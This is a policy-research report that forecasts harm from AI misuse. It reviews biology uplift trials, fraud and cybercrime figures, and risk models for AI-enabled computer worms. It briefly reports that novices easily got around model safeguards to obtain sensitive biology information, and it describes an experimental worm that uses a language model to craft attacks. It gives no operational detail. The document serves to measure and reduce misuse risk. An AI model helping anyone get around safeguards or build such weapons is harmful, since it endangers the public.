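The research organisation RAND published one of the first controlled trials in January 2024. Thirty-six people in teams of three planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots from 2023. The plans were about equally unworkable with and without a chatbot. The chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered the teams, so the trial measured how much help people could get with those safeguards in place.

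OpenAI ran a larger trial in the same period, with 50 students and 50 biologists who had PhDs. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

In early 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Claude helped somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

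Later models helped more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight biology tests, with either the internet alone or the internet and models from 2025. They estimate that AI made the novices about 4.2 times as accurate. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

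In the newest planning trial with a control group, run in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory plan in 16 hours. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Even the best plan had two critical failures.

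Averages like these are hard to convert into an uplift *u*, because a plan with four fatal mistakes fails just as surely as one with seven. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 6.6 failures per plan would leave about 1 plan in 3,700 with none. An average of 4.3 would leave about 1 in 140, and an average of 1.8, the level Anthropic had set in advance as notable, would leave about 1 in 7. Real mistakes are not independent, so these odds are not reliable estimates. But when many things all have to go right, a moderately better model can raise the chance of success much more than it improves the average score. New capability may therefore matter more here than in fraud, where a slightly better written email earns slightly more at most.

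### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A plan also has to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, run by the nonprofit Active Site. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

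Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The organisers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they got, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

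Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This puts *u* at about 0.4, the best available figure for a laboratory, but the interval includes both no effect and a reduction in success. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

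The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that this group did better on 16 of 17 steps, or 21 of 22 in a finer breakdown. These counts are less impressive than they sound, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a small advantage at the start of a task can show up again at every later step.

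Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

### Why a result for one model dates quickly

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then companies had released newer models, and by the end of 2026 the tested models were more than a year old. METR, an evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant (METR 2026). GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and reports that the main shortage is skilled staff, not money.

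One reanalysis suggests that newer models would have done better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

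If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes on this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so good advice from those models is evidence only about the first stage of the work.

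The result is still useful for forecasting harm under a freeze, because it applies directly to models that people can keep using. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so by late 2026 they had very probably passed the general level of the models in the trial, and users can remove any filters on them. If the lag in biology resembles the lag in other skills, the trial roughly shows how much help a novice could get from a free model in 2026. It may understate that help even for unchanged models, since the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work.

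It is much weaker evidence about the best models deployed today. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Treating the model this way is a precaution, which a company can take without proof that a novice would succeed. Still, if capabilities stopped improving today, a model with this suspected ability would remain in use, behind safeguards.

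Anthropic has tested how far AI can replace specialist knowledge in planning. In June 2026 it paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model in September, the teams with specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Neither exercise included a group working without AI, and with only five or six teams, the rankings could easily be due to chance. In a separate June trial, five teams without expert knowledge planned an attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

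### Is hands-on skill the limit?

One side of a long-running dispute holds that information was never the main obstacle. On this view, laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from practice and find hard to write down. An attacker also has to get materials and equipment, so even a chatbot that explained a procedure perfectly would change little. The low success rates in Active Site's trial fit this argument, as does the popularity of YouTube, where people can watch someone else do the work. Anthropic also acknowledges that even for experts, a large gap would remain between having a perfect plan and carrying it out.

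Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They point to the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and to teenagers who do similar work as a hobby. They think the easiest routes to harm require mostly the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard.

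The trial provides some evidence for each side. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practice, but 55% of the control group mastered it without AI, compared with 69% of those who had AI. But most participants failed to complete all three core tasks, despite having eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed. In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of these failures to bad advice rather than poor technique, and better models can fix bad advice.

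None of these trials tested the argument about materials, because Active Site supplied the materials and left out the work of setting up a laboratory. In Anthropic's June planning trial, the teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. A model can tell someone what to buy, but suppliers can still refuse to sell it, for instance after screening an order for synthetic DNA.

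The large number of graduates is also a problem for Jia and colleagues. If so many people already have the basic skills and there are still almost no attacks, something else must be keeping attacks rare. Very few people want to commit mass murder, and most of those who do have no training in biology. AI would matter most if it gave some of these people the ability to carry out an attack, and trials of ordinary volunteers can't measure how many such people there are or how persistent they would be. GovAI warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect. It also recommends starting to pilot trials with experts, who can recognise a model's mistakes and may gain more from it than novices.

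### What experts and forecasters expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

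Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, this would mean the yearly risk had already risen fivefold.

The 1.5% is probably too high as an estimate of what o3 alone does to the risk, for two reasons. First, the experts were estimating the risk in 2028 if AI passed the test by early 2026. Someone who imagines AI passing it that early will also expect much better models by 2028, and under a freeze those models would not exist. Second, the test consists of written questions, and the laboratory trial later showed that a model can score high on such questions and still give a novice little help in the lab.

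A second round of forecasts supports the lower reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, before the results of Active Site's trial were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Forecasters had thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, but overestimated how much that ability would help a novice.

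Although AI had passed the virology test by then, this group put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought this unlikely, and expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

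All these forecasts cover accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks. The surveys don't separate the two, so only some unknown part of the 0.3% is misuse. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a narrower event, an epidemic caused by one person acting alone. It estimates the yearly probability at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus and helps them plan an attack. That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Active Site's trial showed no sign of a gain of ten percentage points from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to rule one out, since the top of its interval for the core tasks corresponds to a gain of almost 11 points.

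The experts in the first study thought that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI could still do this, but frontier models had to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

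### How a small yearly risk adds up

Under a freeze, existing models don't become more dangerous by getting better, but people can use them again every year. If the probability of an event in any one year is *p*, and years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The following table applies this to the forecasts over ten years. It is an illustration, because the forecasters gave a figure only for 2028 and nobody asked them to assume that models had stopped improving.

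| Assumption behind the forecast | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one event in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Second survey, after the trial's results | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| First survey, baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI helps half of non-experts, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| A repeat trial finds fivefold uplift | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| AI helps half of non-experts, no new safeguards | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14.0% |

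Only the difference between two rows can count as harm from AI. For example, if AI raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, it would add 11 percentage points to the ten-year risk, and the other 3 points would exist without AI. The yearly risk would also change over time. If it rose in equal steps from 0.3% to 1.5% over the decade, as more people learned to use the same models, the ten-year risk would be about 9%. Better defences could lower the yearly risk.

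Disagreement among forecasters matters far more than these refinements. In the second survey, a quarter of participants initially put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Over ten years, those yearly risks amount to 0.05% and almost 10%. Expected harm depends on the average of the plausible probabilities, which a few high estimates can pull well above the median. A forecast that uses only the median of 0.3% would probably understate the risk if the high estimates deserve any weight.

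Waiting would not settle the disagreement, because five years without an epidemic would be almost equally likely either way. The chance would be about 98.5% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 92.7% if it were 1.5%. For fraud, a few years of better data could correct a bad estimate. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability is also harder to observe and measure in biology than in hacking, where researchers can check whether an attack works without harming anyone.

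The type of freeze could matter more here than for image abuse or email fraud. Under a strict freeze, the models that Anthropic suspects could help with known weapons stay behind their safeguards. Under a catch-up freeze, somebody could publish an equally capable open-weight model within months, and the experts' 0.4% estimate would no longer apply because it assumes that such models stay closed. If today's best models could already help half of non-experts, the yearly risk might then rise back towards 1.25%, less whatever DNA screening prevents. No trial has found nearly that much help, but no published laboratory trial has tested the models that would be copied.

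## Building the forecast from the cases

Harm in the seven cases is measured in dollars, victims, image files and small probabilities of mass death, so a single total would make little sense. Comparing the cases still shows how quickly existing tools lead to harm, how much further their adoption could spread, and where a forecast depends on AI models improving.

| Case | Time from availability to large harm | Present adoption | Distance from saturation | Dependence on newer models | Quality of data |
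|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked hacking tools | 3 to 4 weeks for Mirai and EternalBlue, about 4 years for Cobalt Strike | Falling for Cobalt Strike | EternalBlue is past its peak, but Mirai attacks were still growing after 8 years | None | Good on major attacks, poor on users |
| Email fraud | 8 months until AI wrote 10% of business email compromise; effect on losses unknown | At least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise in April 2025 | Spam may be close, business email compromise probably far | Low for text, higher for voice | Best on adoption, poor on losses |
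| Reported fraud | Unknown | 4% of losses carry the FBI's AI tag; true share unknown | Far for investment fraud | Unknown | Large counts, weak on causes |
| Cybercrime forums | About 3 years until coding assistants were common | Common for coding, rare for laundering | Close for junk websites, far for hacking | Probably high for coding | Careful reading, no adoption rate |
| Sexual image abuse | About a year | About 1% of known child abuse images | Unclear for stills, far for video | Low for stills, high for video | Counts vary with search effort |
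| Network intrusion | Months, once models could work inside a network | A few documented campaigns | Far | High | Mostly AI companies' own cases |
| Biological weapons | No known attack in which AI mattered | Not measurable | Unknown | Probably high | Small trials and expert forecasts |

Across the cases, how soon a tool causes large harm depends mostly on how much work it leaves to the offender. WannaCry and Mirai spread by themselves and did great damage within weeks. Grok's photo editor needed only a typed request and did great damage within days. Cobalt Strike took years to cause large harm because it left most of the work to its users.

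EternalBlue, Mirai and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also kept attracting users long after release. Attempts to use EternalBlue reached record levels two years after it leaked, although the damage had peaked much earlier. If capabilities stop improving, adoption will therefore probably keep rising for years, but harm may not rise with it.

The cases differ most in how much they depend on newer models, so the effect of a freeze depends on its date. A freeze in 2022 would have prevented nearly all AI abuse videos and autonomous intrusions. A freeze today would prevent neither, because offenders already have models capable of both. The data are also worst for the cases where a single event could do the most harm. For example, we know far more about who writes spam than about who might attempt a biological attack.

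### An illustration using reported losses

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 and assumes that offenders use AI in 15% of offending, close to AI's share of business email compromise. It also assumes that AI raises their takings by 20%, which is a guess. Baseline harm *B* is then 20.9/(1 + 0.15 × 0.20), or about $20.3 billion, and the harm formula gives these results:

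| Situation | Adoption | Uplift | Attributable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15% | 20% | $0.6 billion |
| Wider adoption only | 60% | 20% | $2.4 billion |
| Better models only | 15% | 40% | $1.2 billion |
| Both | 60% | 40% | $4.9 billion |

The total rise is about $4.3 billion. Diffusion alone accounts for $1.8 billion (43%), new capability alone for $0.6 billion (14%), and their interaction for the remaining $1.8 billion (43%).

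These shares depend only on how many times adoption and uplift multiply. Let *A* be the later adoption share divided by today's, and *U* the later uplift divided by today's. As a multiple of today's attributable harm, the rise is

*AU* − 1 = (*A* − 1) + (*U* − 1) + (*A* − 1)(*U* − 1)

Here *A* is 4 and *U* is 2, so the three parts are 3, 1 and 3, out of a total of 7.

Whichever factor is counted second is also credited with the interaction between the two. Counting diffusion first attributes $1.8 billion to diffusion and the remaining $2.4 billion, or 57%, to new models. Counting new models first attributes $0.6 billion, or 14%, to new models and 86% to diffusion. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so people on either side could quote a percentage that supports their position.

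One compromise, called the Shapley value, is to average over every possible order. That gives diffusion 64% of the rise and new capability 36%. Murray and colleagues use a logarithmic variant for cyberattacks, because their factors multiply. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own growth multiple divided by the logarithm of the total growth multiple, so the order no longer matters. In this illustration diffusion would get ln 4/ln 8, or two-thirds. This shares credit fairly but doesn't predict what a policy would achieve. A freeze would still prevent $2.4 billion, and a halt to adoption $3.7 billion.

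The illustration has no dates. If adoption followed the faster of the logistic curves fitted earlier to business email compromise, it would rise from 15% to 60% in just under two years. At the slow rate seen between July 2023 and April 2025, the same rise would take almost ten years.

### Changing the inputs

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Assumption changed | Total rise | Diffusion alone | New capability alone | Interaction |
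|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.3 billion | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Adoption today is 5% | $4.8 billion | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| Adoption today is 30% | $3.5 billion | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Adoption reaches only 30% | $1.8 billion | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Adoption reaches 90% | $6.7 billion | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| Uplift goes from 5% to 10% | $1.1 billion | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Uplift goes from 100% to 200% | $19.1 billion | 43% | 14% | 43% |
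| Uplift goes from 20% to 100% | $11.6 billion | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| Half of the gain in uplift comes from practice and software | $4.3 billion | 71% | 7% | 21% |

The figure used for today's uplift barely affects the split but greatly changes the estimated financial losses. This makes the loss estimate less reliable, because uplift is also the input with the weakest evidence. The last row shows how much the split depends on a definition. If offenders would get half of the improvement by learning to use today's models better, diffusion accounts for most of the rise, whichever order the factors are counted in.

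The table doesn't account for crowding, where wider adoption could make offenders compete for the same victims. If crowding halved the average uplift from today's models, from 20% to 10%, diffusion would add $0.6 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

The baseline is just as uncertain. The FBI counts only the losses that victims report to it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of worldwide losses, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It scales a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals up to the world, and adds figures for security spending. In this estimate, businesses and individuals each lose about $200 billion, and the other $100 billion is spent on defence.

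If the illustration's percentages held worldwide, diffusion alone would add about $44 billion a year, or $9 billion to $87 billion across that interval. That is a big assumption, because defence spending may not rise in proportion to crime. Lukosiute and colleagues relate their total to the damage thresholds at which AI companies might add safeguards. A 0.2% increase in the total would add $1 billion, a 2% increase $10 billion, and a 20% increase $100 billion. In the illustration, AI adds 3% to the baseline today, 12% after diffusion, and 24% if models also improve. Existing models would therefore already have passed the $10 billion threshold, but reaching $100 billion would take new capability as well as diffusion.

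Nobody could confirm this from yearly totals, because an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion is too wide to show a change of 3% or even 24%, as Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge.

### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

The illustration assumes a value for uplift, but researchers led by the organisation SaferAI have tried to derive one from what models can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and a companion paper applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

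The forecast starts with a set of scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend to the most capable state agencies. In one scenario, an amateur alters the bank details on a company's invoices. Others cover ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage.

Next they divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. They keep only the stages where failure would end the attack. They then multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the stage before, to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The baseline values come from past incidents and expert review, and assume attackers get no real help from AI.

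The third step connects these values to scores on two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely an attacker would be to get through a stage using a model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They ask similar questions about the number of attackers, how many attempts they make and the damage.

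For the scenario of ransomware against small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates, discussed them and then made them again. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced those estimates by simulating five different experts.

Finally, a simulation draws a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times across all the experts to produce a distribution of expected yearly damage.

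The companion paper compares the best models of autumn 2025 with a hypothetical model that solves every benchmark task. The paper assumes that all attackers use AI, so its estimate for the 2025 models roughly shows the risk once those models are fully adopted. The estimated risk is higher for the hypothetical model, and the difference is what better models would add. By this estimate, a freeze in autumn 2025 would have prevented some harm even after full adoption. A freeze today would prevent less of that added risk because it would start from better models.

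The amateur invoice fraud showed the largest gain from the 2025 models. That result is shaky because neither benchmark tests persuasion, a language model supplied the estimates, and AI writing alone did not raise the click rate in the German university trial. For ransomware, the estimates implied that more attackers would target small firms, with little change for large ones.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if AI changes nothing, so some of the apparent reduction comes from the shape of the estimates rather than from AI.

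On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Small disagreements also compound when the factors are multiplied. Total harm rises by 46% if AI raises each of the four factors by 10%, and nearly triples if AI raises each by 30%.

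The model also assumes that defenders don't adapt. But companies that lose more money to attackers will spend more on security, and a very profitable attack will attract imitators. Like the harm formula, the method can't account for attacks that nobody carries out today.

Sorting attackers by skill may be another weakness. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified misuse cases that Anthropic had investigated using the same MITRE catalogue, and reports that they challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is.

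### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, covers a much narrower subject in more depth. It considers only worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main bottleneck for such attacks is the "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker full control. EternalBlue was one such exploit. After it leaked, attackers built two very destructive worms within about ten weeks, which suggests that the rest of the work was comparatively easy.

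They divide possible attackers into five classes by skill. For each class *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that its members can build such a worm multiplied by the probability that at least one of them is willing to release it. If *D* is the damage from an attack, the expected damage from the first large worm in a year is

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *p*₅)] × *D*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Simply adding the five probabilities would count some years twice.

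GovAI's model fits the question of a freeze unusually well because its baseline assumes "no further improvements in AI". The increase over that baseline measures only what better models would add. SaferAI's baseline is a world without useful AI, so the increase over it measures what existing models could do. However, GovAI's survey asked only about 2026, which leaves little time for the use of existing models to spread.

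Between July 2025 and January 2026, GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. It asked them to imagine that an open-weight AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage that year rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. The risk model's estimate of the added damage from a first worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

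In this case new capability accounts for most of the risk, but a freeze today might come too late to prevent it. Respondents expected the capability to arrive around 2030, but they answered before Claude Mythos Preview existed. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level, without safeguards, would meet their definition. Open-weight models have since come close to that level in some hacking tests, though these tests don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the models. If the definition has already been met, any future harm from these worms would count as diffusion of existing capability instead of new capability.

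The bottleneck may also be less fixed than the model assumes. CleverHans, a research group, describes an experimental worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine, so patching one flaw would not stop it. If the worm worked reliably outside a laboratory, an attacker might not need an elite exploit.

### Two earlier forecasts

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, a growth rate of 32% a year. The forecast must cover all fraud, with AI making it grow faster, because $12.3 billion is nearly all the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2023. People often misread it as a forecast of losses from AI fraud alone. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Deloitte scored 26 of the FBI's complaint types for their exposure to AI and simulated three scenarios,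 and the $40 billion figure came from the most aggressive one.

The forecast looks accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Losses would now have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 26%, they would reach about $33 billion that year.

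Even if Deloitte's forecast proved exactly right, we would learn little about AI's effect on losses. Losses also grew by 32% a year between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so anyone could have made the same forecast by extending that trend, without considering generative AI. Deloitte expected criminals to use "increasingly sophisticated, yet affordable" AI, which combines better models with wider access. We therefore can't use its forecast to estimate how much of the growth would continue if capabilities stopped improving.

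Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more cautious assessment of the period to 2027. As Koch (2026) reports in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, the agency thought AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and frequent, and it expected attackers to exploit known flaws sooner after disclosure. It thought only highly capable groups would make full use of frontier AI in the near term. A wider range of attackers would adapt commercial and open-source models, so for most attackers the agency was mainly forecasting that AI use would spread.

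The forecast's direction looks right, since ransomware gangs have listed more victims and attackers have exploited more flaws. Proxyrack's *Global Cybercrime Report 2026* (2026) describes FunkSec, a ransomware group whose developers said they were not coders. The group used AI to write working malware and reportedly claimed 113 victims by March 2025. This fits the expectation that less skilled attackers would gain from models already on the market.

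The evidence on severity is mixed. Total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025, while the median payment rose by 368%. Both can happen if fewer victims pay and the small payments disappear. Exploitation has become faster, as predicted, but most of that change came before AI could write working exploits. The assessment, at least as Koch relays it, also gave no numbers, so almost any increase in attacks would count as a correct prediction, even though it wouldn't show that AI had caused the increase.

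### Why yearly averages mislead

Only two data-destroying worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Together, they average about $650 million a year over the 17 years to 2025. But both attacks happened in 2017, so worms of this size caused about $11 billion in damage that year and none in the other sixteen.

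The record also leaves out what nearly happened. Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to the code, such as removing WannaCry's off switch or NotPetya's focus on Ukraine, could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. If a worm like that has a 1% chance of appearing each year, it adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, which is more than the average yearly loss from everything observed. Yet a decade of records would most likely not include one.

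GovAI's survey shows how much such events can dominate an estimate. The median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would do between $100 million and $1 billion of damage in 2026, and a chance of just under 0.1% that they would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The second range is 10,000 times as costly, so it contributes almost 50 times as much to the expected loss. Experts estimated total expected damage at about $15 billion a year even without better AI. Halstead and Righetti consider this implausibly high because it is more than ten times what the historical record suggests. Answering 0.01% instead of just under 0.1% would have lowered the estimate by several billion dollars, and nobody has the data to tell which answer is better.

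Large events can also change the shares of harm attributed to diffusion and new capability. In the illustration, new capability alone adds $0.6 billion a year. If better models also created a 5% yearly chance of a worm that causes $10 billion in harm, the expected harm from new capability would rise to $1.1 billion a year, even though no such worm would appear in 19 years out of 20.

A forecast should therefore keep ordinary crime separate from rare disasters. The harm formula suits fraud, where a million complaints a year make the average fairly stable. For worms, very large thefts and biological attacks, the forecast should instead estimate the chance that damage exceeds a given level, such as $10 billion, and how much a freeze would change that chance. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such probabilities to an expected loss. They also recommend modelling extreme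 cases separately, because experts find it hard to include them when asked for an average.

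## Dividing safety work between deployed models and the frontier

AI companies, governments and charities have a limited number of people working on misuse. Some do deployment-side work, which reduces harm from models that are already available. They monitor for abuse, check payments, patch software and help victims. Others do frontier-side work on unreleased models. They test capabilities, build safeguards, decide whether to release the models and protect the weights from theft.

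The argument for moving people to deployment-side work has three premises: most of the harm expected from misuse over the next few years will come from capabilities already available, deployment-side work can reduce this harm with reasonable effort, and frontier-side work does little to reduce it. If all three are true, the next unit of effort, such as a year of a researcher's time, should go to deployment-side work.

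Rescorla (2026) presents much of this argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Rescorla thinks that open models are already powerful enough for many purposes and that nobody can stop sophisticated users from misusing them, so policy has to deal with the resulting harm. Rescorla expects that even if models stopped improving today, both legitimate and malicious users would keep finding new uses for them, often just by connecting them to new tools.

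### Does most of the harm come from existing capabilities?

Wider use of today's models would probably add more harm from fraud than better models would. In the illustration using losses reported to the FBI, wider use alone added three times as much harm as better models alone, although the inputs were partly guesses.

Rare catastrophes could reverse this. If new models added a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people, the average size implied by the earlier model of lone attackers, they would add 140 expected deaths a year. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the added risk would be equivalent to about $1.8 billion a year, the same amount that diffusion alone added in the illustration. No survey or trial could detect such a small change in probability.

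If the illustration's percentages hold worldwide, however, diffusion would add about $44 billion a year, and new models would have to add about 0.24 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic to match it. That is more than the entire risk of 0.2% that the median forecaster gave after Active Site's laboratory trial. But before the results came out, a quarter of the same forecasters had put the risk at 1% or more. The premise is therefore plausible under the median forecast but doubtful if the high forecasts are given weight.

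### What deployment-side measures have achieved

The most impressive figure is for anti-spam work. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as many spam emails if companies did not invest in stopping them. The estimate covers all anti-spam work, so it doesn't show what one more engineer would achieve.

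Through Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI finds people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them before they send more money. In the first year it contacted 4,323 people, 76% of whom had not realised they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them about $286 million, or $66,000 each. That equals about 4% of the $7.2 billion that victims lost to such frauds in 2025. But nobody can observe how much more each person would have sent without the warning. A gang that loses one victim can also use the time to look for another, which is easier if a chatbot handles the opening conversations.

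Frozen transfers are easier to measure. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments in 3,020 cases worth $848 million, and banks froze $562 million, about two-thirds. That rate would not hold for all losses, because the team can only act when a victim reports quickly. The frozen money was about 3% of the $16.6 billion that victims reported losing that year.

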